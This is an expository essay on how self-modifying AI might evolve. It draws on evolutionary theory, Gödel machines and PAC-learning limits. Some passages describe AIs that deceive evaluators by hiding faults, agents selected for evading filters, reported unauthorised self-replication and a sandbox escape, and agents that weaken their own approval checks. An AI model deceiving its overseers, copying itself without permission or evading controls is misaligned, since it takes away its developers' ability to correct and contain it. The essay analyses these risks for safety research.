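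Copying learned traits can reduce generality. Someone who spends forty years on nothing but tax law may become bad at learning anything else, but their children are born with the usual ability to learn. Biological reproduction thus resets the specialisation each generation acquires during life. Species do become specialists, as koalas did in eating eucalyptus, but through selection over many generations rather than by inheriting individuals' habits. An AI that copies its trained state passes on its narrowing along with its skills. Developers could imitate the biological reset by training each successor from scratch, or by keeping an early, broad version to go back to.

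### Deciding what to keep

In natural selection, a variant spreads if it leaves more descendants, whatever else it does, whereas a designer can select by any standard. A wolf that backs away from every fight over food may raise fewer cubs, but dog breeders have often favoured such meekness. The designer of an AI could keep whichever version learns the widest range of unfamiliar tasks. Natural selection favours that kind of breadth only where it produces more descendants.

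Selection also needs a population, because it works by changing the proportions of different variants. A single bacterium can mutate but can't evolve, whereas a program can improve through a series of careful edits even if only one version exists at any time.

Natural selection has changed some of its own mechanisms. Mutation rates can evolve, and so did sexual reproduction, which shuffles genes into new combinations. These changes had to spread through populations like any other trait, whereas a self-modifying AI could revise its redesign procedure in an afternoon. If it found that its tests kept missing a certain kind of bug, it could write better tests, and every later edit would have to pass them. In Lo and Zhao's model, the agent decides how many variants of itself to generate and test. Yudkowsky argues more generally that any intelligence an AI has, however primitive, becomes a tool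 for building more. This could accelerate redesign, but a fault in the revised procedure would affect everything built with it.

### How redesign can go wrong

Designers act on beliefs, and a false belief can do more damage than a bad mutation. A harmful mutation starts in one individual, which tends to leave fewer descendants, while the rest of the population continues without the mutation. If an AI wrongly concludes that part of its code is useless and deletes it from all 10,000 of its copies, every copy loses whatever that part did.

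Yudkowsky gives an example of how deliberate redesign could make a system narrower by accident. A region of the human brain seems to specialise in recognising faces, so someone designing a mind that never needs to recognise a face might leave it out. But evidence from brain damage suggests that the region also helps people acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise, so the designer would have mistaken a general ability for a specialised one and removed it.

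A mistake in the evaluator is worse, because it affects every edit. When an agent in Lo and Zhao's model judges its variants against the wrong target, generating more variants only brings it to the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving. A self-improving lineage can pass the error from one generation to the next. Natural selection partly guards against this because it acts on what happens to a variant, not on a prediction, though Lo and Zhao warn that this correction may be slow.

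The model also shows why relying on a single design is risky. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and individuals whose behaviour suits the other state leave no offspring. Suppose the more common state occurs in 90 per cent of generations. A lineage in which everyone's behaviour suits that state does slightly better in most generations, but has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting for 20 of them (0.9²⁰). A large lineage in which a tenth of each generation suits the rare state always has survivors. Biologists call this bet hedging. Some desert plants do it by producing seeds that don't all germinate in the same year.

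A designer can keep spare versions too, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does roughly that with its archive of diverse agents. The spares only help if their weaknesses differ, and agents that entered the archive by passing the same faulty test may all have the same weakness.

Designers often can't foresee much, and neural networks are so opaque that their developers have to try things and see what works. Boudry and Friederich compare this to plant breeding, where breeders still bombard genes with radiation and keep the useful mutants. On problems with a huge number of possible combinations, evolutionary search often does better than deliberate design. Present-day AI development therefore combines the two. People and models propose informed changes, but they still need a lot of trial and error to find the good ones.

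### Whether self-designing AI would still undergo natural selection

Natural selection can continue even when changes are made with foresight. The biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it (variation, heredity and differential reproduction) can be met whatever the source of the variation, and whether or not anyone decides which variants reproduce. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used these conditions to argue, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that competition would produce selfish AI.

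As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, AI development meets all three conditions. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, because staying alive and gathering resources help almost any organism to reproduce. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when animals help their relatives or return favours. Hendrycks thinks those circumstances are unlikely to apply to AIs far more capable than people. Competition should therefore favour AIs that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints, and it could do so very quickly because AI generations are short.

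Competition can favor dishonest AI systems even if nobody wants it to. Suppose one company sells an AI sales agent that is always honest, and another sells one that exaggerates when customers are unlikely to check. If the second agent brings in more money, more businesses will buy it, and its maker will base the next version on it.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how accurate the copying is and how smoothly fitness changes from one design to the next. They think the most important dimension for predicting what AI will be like is whether intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can direct variation, selection or both, and Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more.

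| Case | Source of variation | What decides which variants multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | Random mutation | Which cells survive and divide |
| Dog breeding | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The breeders' choices |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Edits written by a language model | Mostly scores on coding tests that people chose |
| An AGI redesigning itself, with no rivals | Its own proposed edits | Its own evaluator |
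| AI agents copying themselves unsupervised | Edits, copying errors and borrowed code | Which copies obtain and keep computing power |

Biologists usually consider an animal population domesticated if people control which individuals breed, and say it "goes feral" if the animals regain that control. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Developers similarly make deception a disadvantage when they retrain or withdraw a deceptive model. Domesticated animals and AIs can still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich point out, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AIs for lethality.

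Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when it could design its own improvements. On this view, an AGI that redesigned itself would choose new features by its own criteria, as a breeder does, so the selection would be at least as guided as selection by humans.

This seems right for one system without rivals. If there were several, natural selection could still act between them, even if each planned its own redesign carefully. Similarly, a market can drive out a firm whose owners deliberately put something else ahead of profit. If computing power went to whichever self-improvers were best at acquiring it, lineages that tried hard to acquire it would come to dominate, even if most had started with other goals.

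Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can have results nobody intended. They take some reassurance from aviation and nuclear power, competitive industries that became safer because customers and regulators rewarded safety. But they concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its makers don't understand how it works inside.

### Breeders and ecosystems

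Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). In a *breeder* scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, a computer world in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processing time, is a small, safely confined ecosystem. Cheating and parasitism reliably appear in such systems, even among very simple programs.

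Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that which of the machine's agents produce offspring depends mainly on their scores on two sets of coding problems, both chosen by people. This makes the process a breeding programme, although its mutations are unusually clever.

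A more difficult objection is that developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which might make them harder to control, whereas farmers bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, which did not. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control, because ability does not bring a desire for dominance with it. But chess is a weak test, because a program can get better at it without gaining any information about the people who run it, whereas a system that gets better at programming and persuasion acquires skills that would be useful for escaping. Boudry is right that ability isn't a motive, but selection can begin without a motive, when some variants behave in ways that get them copied more often.

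Imperfect control could make the problem worse. If a security filter deletes 99 of every 100 self-copying agents, the survivors are likely to be those best at avoiding it, and their copies will inherit whatever helped them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. The researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be centralised and complete.

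That would be hard to achieve with models whose weights anyone can download, because thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of separate breeders, who bred them for different purposes, so he thinks having many selectors makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. He also says that when someone selects an AI for addictiveness or hacking, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

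The distinction is less clear when people copy something without knowing why it spreads. Darwin had an intermediate category, "unconscious selection", for breeders who favoured some animals without planning to change the breed. An AI agent might spread because it subtly encourages users to recommend it. Humans would make every copy, but few would have chosen that trait if they had known about it. Boudry would call it redundant to describe the agent as selfish, just as it is redundant to say that poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. The cases differ because poodle owners know they are getting a fluffy dog, while the agent's users don't know about the trait that makes it spread.

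### Deception, escape and where the sides agree

Boudry published a shorter version of his objections in PNAS as *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can fail, because developers will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and somewhat risky. He points out that breeders also chose dogs by their traits for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

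They disagree more about deception. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its success doesn't affect how many copies are made. He regards its apparent deception as an imitation of the human writing it learned from. That may be true after deployment, but during development a model's answers do affect which versions survive. If a version scores well by hiding a fault and developers keep it for its score, deceptive behaviour has raised its fitness, whether or not the model has any desires. Boudry and Friederich would still ask for evidence that the trait builds up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, which nobody in the exchange provides.

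There is better evidence that AIs can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and another in which they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. A reader of Boudry's essay mentioned a more recent incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of these cases is natural selection yet, as Müller and colleagues say of the two studies. For that, the copies would have to differ in heritable ways and compete for many generations without people deciding which ones continue. But AIs are beginning to reproduce without permission, which is probably the hardest condition to meet.

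Both sides believe that blind evolution among autonomous AIs would be dangerous and that it differs fundamentally from controlled breeding. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs help hunt down the feral ones. Müller and colleagues think the possible harm is so great that regulators should act on the worst plausible outcome. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

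Whether selection would keep an AI lineage general is a separate question from whether it would make the lineage dangerous. Breeders who want a versatile assistant can select for versatility, but an open environment favours whatever gets copied most, and that may not require much intelligence. The rabies virus, an example given by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, manipulates its mammalian hosts despite being extremely simple. If descendants of an AGI escaped and had to compete for computing power, a small program that was good at copying itself and little else might displace its more general relatives.

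## Theorems on what self-modification does to learning

### A machine that waits for a proof

A system that redesigns itself based on a false belief can damage every copy of itself. The strictest safeguard would be to require a mathematical proof, before each edit, that the edit will help. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out how a computer could do this in *Gödel Machines*. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that formal statements can refer to themselves.

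A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the *proof searcher*, searches for rewrites of the machine's code and for proofs that they would be useful. Its proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the *utility function*, which defines success. A typical utility function is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The initial code has to include a description of itself, which is possible, just as it is possible to write a program that prints its own text.

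The machine makes a rewrite only after proving this inequality, which Schmidhuber calls the *target theorem*:

u(make the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Here u is expected utility. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the axioms and the proof searcher. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the change increases expected utility as measured by the old one, so the machine can't simply assign itself enormous rewards.

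Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes this test is "globally optimal", because the right-hand side accounts for every other rewrite the searcher might find later. If a rewrite would yield a lifetime reward of 110 and waiting for a better one would yield 145, the inequality is false, and a machine with true axioms will never prove it. The comparison also covers later self-changes, so the machine won't damage its ability to improve unless the gain outweighs the loss. But global optimality only means that acting now is better than waiting, given the machine's utility function, axioms and search method, so a much better program may exist that the machine would never find.

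### Improvements without proofs

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so a Gödel machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a modification is an improvement. A Gödel machine can still work, because it only needs proofs for the rewrites it adopts.

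Time is probably the greater obstacle. The proof searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If each extra bit halves that share, finding a proof with a 40-bit program could take about a trillion times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's efficiency theorem leaves out this factor because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof. The machine could later speed up its own searcher, but only after finding a proof that the change was worthwhile.

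Some proofs should be easy, because doubling the speed of a subroutine that the machine uses constantly will almost certainly save more time than the change takes to install. But nobody knows how to write axioms that would imply, for example, that retraining a language model on a different mixture of text will make it better at law. Zhang and colleagues also find no evidence that current language models have the complete access to their own workings that a Gödel machine has from the start.

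Schmidhuber answers that people face the same limits of provability. That is true, but engineers regularly adopt changes they can test and can't prove, and practical self-modifying AI systems do the same.

### Why an optimal rewrite can make the machine narrower

A Gödel machine has a reason to stay general only if its utility function rewards performance across many tasks. Schmidhuber's examples include a machine rewarded only for settling Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as quickly as possible. That machine would gain nothing by staying good at unrelated tasks.

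Schmidhuber also describes environments in which a machine maximises reward "by becoming dumb". If the best possible life consists of repeating one rewarding action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This rewrite would be globally optimal, but it would remove the machine's general ability to learn. At least for a system that can edit every part of itself, this is a counterexample to Pei Wang's view that a self-improver's capacity to adapt stays general.

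Designers can choose a broader goal. Schmidhuber's survey of AI's history, *2006* (2007), gives the example of a utility function that adds up reward over a sequence of tasks. Even then, the machine might give up one subject to gain in others. If it scores 50 in each of ten subjects, a rewrite that raises nine scores to 60 and lowers the tenth to 0 would raise its average to 54. Schmidhuber's framework permits a utility function based on the average, which would favour this rewrite, but also one based on the lowest score, which would rule it out.

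Requiring proof might itself lead a machine to specialise. Mathematics and programming are much easier to describe with axioms than medicine or diplomacy, so even a machine with a perfectly balanced utility function could find most of its provable improvements in a few formal subjects. Its other abilities might improve much more slowly, though they would not necessarily get worse.

### Learning from a limited number of examples

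Instead of asking for proof that every edit is useful, one can ask whether self-modification leaves a system able to learn at all. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a mathematical answer. (The first of these is Charles Wang of Columbia University, not Pei Wang.)

They use a standard of learning called *PAC*, for "probably approximately correct". A learner receives m labelled examples, which come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution, and picks a rule from a set H. The rule's *risk*, R, is its average error on new examples from the same distribution. The set H is PAC learnable if some learner can always pick a rule ĥ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

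R(ĥ) ≤ lowest risk of any rule in H + ε

Given enough examples, the learner must achieve this for any positive ε and δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it must come within 5 percentage points of the best rule in at least 99 per cent of cases. The guarantee is *distribution-free* if the same number of examples is enough for every distribution.

Whether such a guarantee is possible depends on the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* of H, which is the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule has a threshold and labels numbers above it positive and all others negative. These rules can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative, so their VC dimension is 1. A set of rules with a high VC dimension has a high *capacity*, which means it can fit many patterns, including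 meaningless ones.

High capacity makes a good score on the training examples less informative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between training error and true error is, for every rule in the set at once, no more than about

c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where K is the VC dimension and c is a constant. Setting c to 1 and δ to 0.05 gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. With 100 examples, the difference is at most 22 percentage points if K is 2. If K is 100, the formula gives 101 points, which rules nothing out. It would take 10,000 examples to bring that down to about 10 points.

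### The five kinds of edit

Wang and colleagues divide self-modification into five kinds, according to which part of the learner changes. Their theorem depends on how each kind affects the set of rules the learner can choose from.

| Kind | Example of an edit | Effect on the available rules |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Switching to a different training method | None, unless the new settings also change what the model can express |
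| Representational | Adding features or a searchable memory | Adds new rules |
| Architectural | Adding layers or sending some problems to tools | Depends on what the new design can compute |
| Substrate | Moving to a different computer | None between general-purpose computers, but too little memory can remove rules |
| Metacognitive | Changing how the system selects and approves edits | None directly, but it can prevent edits that add too many |

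A better training method can't overcome the limit on a learner with infinite capacity, because that limit comes from the rules available to the learner and applies however it chooses among them.

Moving to a smaller computer can damage learning in a different way. The threshold rules have a VC dimension of only 1, so they are easy to learn on an ordinary computer. But a machine with only 1,000 possible memory states can store at most 1,000 different thresholds, and it will fail if the right one is not among them. Wang and colleagues prove that no machine with a fixed number of memory states can learn thresholds over all the whole numbers. A self-modifying system that moved to a smaller computer could therefore lose an ability even though the VC dimension of the rules it was designed to learn had not changed.

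### The limit on reachable capacity

An agent's *policy-reachable family* contains every rule available to any version of the agent that could result from edits its own policy would accept. The theorem is that self-modification preserves distribution-free learnability if and only if this whole family has finite VC dimension.

Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. Each version of an agent could contain a single fixed rule, and so have a VC dimension of 0. But if the agent can switch to any such version after seeing the data, it can still fit any data by choosing the right version.

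The proof that bounded capacity is sufficient relies on the formula above. If the whole family has a VC dimension of at most K, then with high probability every rule in it has a training error within some small amount g of its true error. The learner picks the rule with the lowest training error. That rule's true error is at most g above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of the best available rule, and that in turn is at most g above the best rule's true error. The learner's choice therefore has a true error within 2g of the best rule in the agent's current version, and enough examples make g arbitrarily small. This holds for any sequence of edits, because the formula covers all the rules in the family at once.

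For the other direction, suppose the family's capacity is infinite. Then no fixed number of examples is always enough. Take 100 examples. The family can label some set of 200 points in every possible way. Suppose the examples are drawn uniformly from those points, whose labels were fixed beforehand by coin tosses. The learner sees at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so its expected error is at least 25 per cent, even though some rule in the family labels all 200 correctly. The same argument works for any other number of examples, because the family can also label some set of twice that many points in every possible way.

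### How improvements can add up to a loss of learning

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that classifies numbers between −1 and 1. It evaluates a polynomial at each number and assigns a positive label if the result is positive. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 adjustable weights and crosses zero at most d times, which gives these rules a VC dimension of d + 1. The agent may raise the degree by one whenever that increases its utility.

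A degree-99 polynomial has 100 weights, which can be set to give it any chosen values at 100 distinct points. The classifier can therefore fit any labelling of 100 examples, even one produced by coin tosses, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that it has learned anything.

The agent can reach this state through edits that each raise its measured utility. Suppose the correct rule is "positive above zero", but one label in ten is wrong, both in the training data and in new examples. The agent has 100 evenly spaced training points. Ten have wrong labels, and none of these ten are next to each other, at the ends or next to zero. A polynomial of degree 1 crosses zero once and matches 90 of the 100 labels. To match a wrong label as well, the polynomial has to cross zero just before that point and again just after it, so the agent matches one more training label for every two degrees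 it adds. The results below assume that the crossings fall midway between neighbouring points.

| Degree | VC dimension | Accuracy on training examples | Expected accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 91% | 89.2% |
| 11 | 12 | 95% | 86% |
| 21 | 22 | 100% | 82% |

Training accuracy alone would not take the agent to degree 99, because accuracy can't rise after degree 21 and doesn't improve at the even degrees before that. Wang and colleagues' proof that an agent will keep adding capacity forever also assumes that the utility function includes a bonus for capacity itself, and that an edit that adds capacity and fits the data is always available. With even a tiny bonus, every increase in degree raises utility, so the agent passes degree 99 and keeps going.

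Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake, though an agent might come to value flexibility because it expects to need it. The agent in the proof is also shortsighted, since it accepts any edit that provably raises its utility immediately. A Gödel machine that maximised future reward would compare the long-term results, and it would have no reason to adopt a higher degree that made its predictions worse. So the theorem gives a condition under which learning loses its guarantee, but it doesn't show that most self-improvers would meet that condition.

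### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule to keep an agent within the limit. An edit has to pass two gates:

- **Validation:** the new version's error on a separate set of examples must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is the largest difference to expect between validation error and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
- **Capacity:** the new version's rules must belong to a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples m.

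The margin includes ε_V twice because the old version may look worse than it is and the new version may look better. With high probability, each accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. If the agent starts with an error of 30 per cent, the best rule under the cap has an error of 10 per cent, and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most ten edits.

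In the polynomial example, the validation gate would normally reject the move from degree 1 to degree 3, because accuracy on new examples falls from 90 to 89.2 per cent. A cap of one unit of capacity for every ten training examples would set K at 10, which would limit the agent to degree 9 and rule out degree 99 whatever its validation score.

The cap is necessary because an agent that tries enough rules can pass a validation test by luck. If it tries about a million useless rules on 20 validation examples, on average about one will get all 20 right. Capping capacity limits how many different patterns of answers the agent can try, so a safe margin can be calculated.

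That margin can be very hard to meet. With K = 10, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, a validation set of 1,000 examples gives an ε_V of about 11 points. The required improvement is then over 22 points, which is impossible for an agent with a 10 per cent error rate. The agent would need about 32,500 validation examples to accept a measured improvement of 5 points with τ set at 1 point.

In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues set the constant c to 0.1, which would reduce 32,500 to 325. But 0.1 is too low for a worst-case guarantee. With c = 0.1, the formula would limit the gap between training error and true error to about 10 percentage points, yet the degree-99 classifier can fit 100 coin tosses perfectly and still have a true error of 50 per cent. A developer therefore has to choose between a strict rule that rejects many good edits and a practical one without the full guarantee.

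The guarantee also holds only if the agent cannot weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues require either that the approval procedure never changes or that every change to it keeps the same cap. Pei Wang's argument similarly depends on an outermost procedure that remains in place through all the other edits. The Two-Gate rule still allows open-ended improvement because the cap can rise as the agent collects more data.

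### Large networks often do better than the worst case

The most obvious objection is that large neural networks often generalise well even when their capacity is far too high for these guarantees to apply. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating a network's capacity as a constant times W × log W, where W is the number of weights. With a constant of 1, a network with 25 million weights would have a capacity of about 426 million. Image classifiers of roughly that size have worked well after training on only about a million pictures. They could have memorised random labels for those pictures, but when the labels are meaningful, training tends to find rules that also work on new pictures.

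Wang and colleagues accept that a single oversized model may generalise well, but argue that an agent which repeatedly expands its capacity accumulates risk, and that no built-in preference for good rules can reliably prevent this. That is plausible, but they don't prove it. Their theorem shows that a guarantee disappears, but a learner may still learn without one. Developers have also enlarged language models many times without making them worse at learning, although they usually enlarged the training data too, in line with the Two-Gate rule.

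Measuring the capacity of a system that changes in several ways at once is a more practical difficulty. The main results deal with one kind of edit at a time. Wang and colleagues say that the same limit applies to combined edits, but that limiting each part separately would not be enough. For example, a polynomial of degree 5 can cross zero at most five times, but feeding the output of one into a second and then a third can produce a polynomial that crosses zero 125 times. They say the key open problem is finding a usable estimate of capacity for such combinations.

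### A learner can keep its guarantee and still become a specialist

PAC learnability differs from generality because it compares a learner only with the best rule in its own set, even if that set is very poor. The learner that rewrote itself to consider only straight lines has very low capacity and satisfies the theorem, but it can never learn a curve. The theorem protects against too much capacity for the available data, whereas a system that narrows its own learning method may end up with too little.

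The guarantee also assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones. A self-modifying system might change the work it receives. If it becomes better at programming, for instance, people may give it more programming work, and it may then make further edits based on that work. The theorem does not cover its performance in a field that was absent from the data.

Even a distribution that includes many fields can favour a specialist. Suppose 90 per cent of the examples are about programming and 10 per cent are about medicine, and the system has an error of 20 per cent in both. An edit reduces the programming error to 10 per cent but raises the medical error to 60 per cent. The overall error falls from 20 to 15 per cent, so the edit can pass both gates if the validation set is large enough. A developer who wanted to preserve breadth could require a separate validation test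 for each field, although each test would need enough examples.

Developers might try to use corrections to repair a system that had narrowed. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the capacity limit to such corrections, and argues that a limited number of them may no longer generalise if the system's capacity grows without constraint. A system that can memorise 100 corrections separately could answer those cases correctly without changing how it handles similar ones. As with the original theorem, this removes a guarantee but doesn't show that corrections would usually fail.

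### When a higher score means a wider range

A self-modifying system might score better because it can solve new problems, or because it is faster at finding solutions it could already reach. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates these two causes with an experiment on small programs. Each program has eight inputs and a tree of seven logic gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. All the gates start as AND, and a search procedure has to change them until the program gives the right output for every combination of inputs.

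When the procedure is allowed to change all seven gates, it can produce 3⁷ = 2,187 different programs. Trying them blindly took an average of 1,094 checks to find the right one. The average fell to about 10 when each failed check returned an example the program had got wrong and the procedure skipped candidates that would fail on the same example. Both methods could eventually solve the same 2,187 problems.

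Changing the permissions instead changed which problems could be solved. A procedure that may edit only the four gates next to the inputs can produce just 81 programs. Lu proves that it cannot solve some problems however well it searches, because they require a different gate at the top of the tree. Permission to edit that gate makes those problems solvable but adds candidates to search. The average number of checks with feedback rises from 5.6 for the 81 problems to 10.4 for the full 2,187.

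For a system with limited time, though, speed can matter as much as range in Lu's sense. The faster method never needed more than 35 checks, so with a limit of 35 it would solve all 2,187 problems, while blind search would solve fewer than 2 per cent on average. Under such a limit, the faster method has much more generality of behaviour. The experiment used fixed search procedures and no trained AI model, so it doesn't show which kind of gain a self-modifying AI would make.

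Lu also points out that a good score is not enough to justify replacing a system with its proposed successor. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of useless changes, and a system independently tries 20 useless changes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Lu proposes limiting the chance of error across the whole series of replacements, using fresh tests for each one, and allowing for differences between the tests and the work the system will do.

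## Mathematical models of evolution and self-design

The theorems on learning concern one learner and its data. They leave out competition between versions of a system that receive different amounts of computing power. Biologists have modeled this kind of competition mathematically for about a century, and in 2026 researchers extended their models to AIs that design their own successors. The models show the conditions necessary for selection to improve anything. With one further step, they also suggest when selection would preserve generality.

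### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Suppose a population contains several types of individual. Type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and has fitness wᵢ and a value zᵢ for some trait, such as body weight. A bar means the population average, so w̄ is the mean fitness and z̄ is the mean trait value.

The mean weight changes in two steps. Selection first changes the shares. A type with twice the average fitness doubles its share, and in general the share of type i becomes xᵢwᵢ/w̄. The offspring may then differ from their parents. If the offspring of type i weigh dᵢ more than their parents on average, the new mean is

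new z̄ = Σ xᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + dᵢ)

The covariance of fitness and weight, Cov(w, z), equals Σ xᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄. It is positive if heavier types tend to leave more offspring. Subtracting the old mean from the new one therefore gives

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + Σ xᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)dᵢ

This is the Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price. The covariance term is the effect of selection. The other term is the effect of differences between parents and offspring, weighted toward the types that reproduce most. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) treats the formula as a simple rule for splitting the change in an average into two parts. The equation is always true, but using it to make predictions requires knowing the fitnesses and the differences.

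The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so if all offspring are exact copies of their parents (every dᵢ is 0),

change in w̄ = Var(w)/w̄

A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published a version of this result in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection.

If two types have equal shares, one with fitness 1 and the other with fitness 2, the mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean should rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Counting the offspring gives the same answer. The fitter type leaves twice as many offspring, so the shares become one third and two thirds, and the new mean is about 1.67. A generation later it is 1.8. The mean can approach 2 but never pass it, because copying creates no new types and selection can only spread the best one already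 there.

### When offspring differ from their parents

The guarantee no longer holds once offspring can mutate. In the same example, suppose a quarter of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the less fit type. The shares return to one half each and the mean stays at 1.5. If half of them mutate, the mean falls to 1.33. Selection still adds 0.17 in both cases, but mutation subtracts at least that much. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes, and *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) credits Price with working out what Fisher meant.

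*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) proves the same split and treats each mutation as a natural experiment. The mutant offspring is like a treated patient, and its parent is the control. The comparison is valid only if mutations arise whether or not they would help. An AI that edits itself where it expects to gain breaks that condition, much as doctors would bias a trial by giving the drug only to patients they expected to recover.

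The arithmetic still holds for such an AI, however, and the mutation term can now be positive. If every successor has a fitness 0.1 higher than its parent's, mean fitness rises by 0.1 even when the parents are identical and there are no differences for selection to act on. If the edits lower fitness on average, mean fitness falls unless selection offsets the loss.

Frequent mutation can also change which type wins. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape, where each point is a possible design and its height is the design's fitness. A type on a tall, narrow peak reproduces quickly, but most changes to it are harmful, while a type on a low, broad peak reproduces more slowly but can change a lot without harm. When mutations are large or frequent enough, the slower type takes over. This is called *survival of the flattest*.

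Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for bell-shaped peaks. In the long run, a population on such a peak multiplies in each generation by

w_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here w_max is the fitness at the top of the peak, d is the number of traits that can vary, and ν is the squared ratio of the typical mutation size to the width of the peak. The table compares two peaks when d is 2, a tall one and a low one that is ten times as wide.

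| Peak | Growth when mutations are a tenth of the tall peak's width | Growth when mutations are as large as the tall peak's width |
|---|---|---|
| Tall and narrow (top fitness 2) | 1.81 | 0.76 |
| Low and wide (top fitness 1.5) | 1.49 | 1.36 |

The population on the tall peak easily outcompetes the one on the low peak when mutations are small. It shrinks when mutations are large, while the population on the low peak still grows by more than a third each generation.

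Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found this effect in two populations of a virus that infects animals. Population A grew faster than population B under ordinary conditions. A drug that causes mutations reduced A's advantage as the dose rose, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre B grew faster. A second drug also helped B. To check the explanation, the researchers bred 24 lines from each population while keeping selection as weak as possible, so that harmful mutations could build up. They estimated that the average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in A as in B.

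*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that survival of the flattest is a case of survival of the fittest, because tolerance of mutation is part of what makes a type fit when mutation is common. Software can evolve the same tolerance. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer over the course of the experiment, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common.

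A self-modifying AI could face a similar trade-off if many of its edits were faulty. The next careless edit might break the version with the best score, and a lineage built on a plainer design could overtake it. But a design that tolerates edits may still be narrow. For example, a chess program could keep working after almost any change to its code and still only play chess.

### A one-way tree of designs

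Harris doesn't think random mutation is a good model of self-design, because an AI may design a successor that has little in common with itself. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage will almost never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an infinite tree. Each program is a point on the tree, and its branches lead to the successors it might design.

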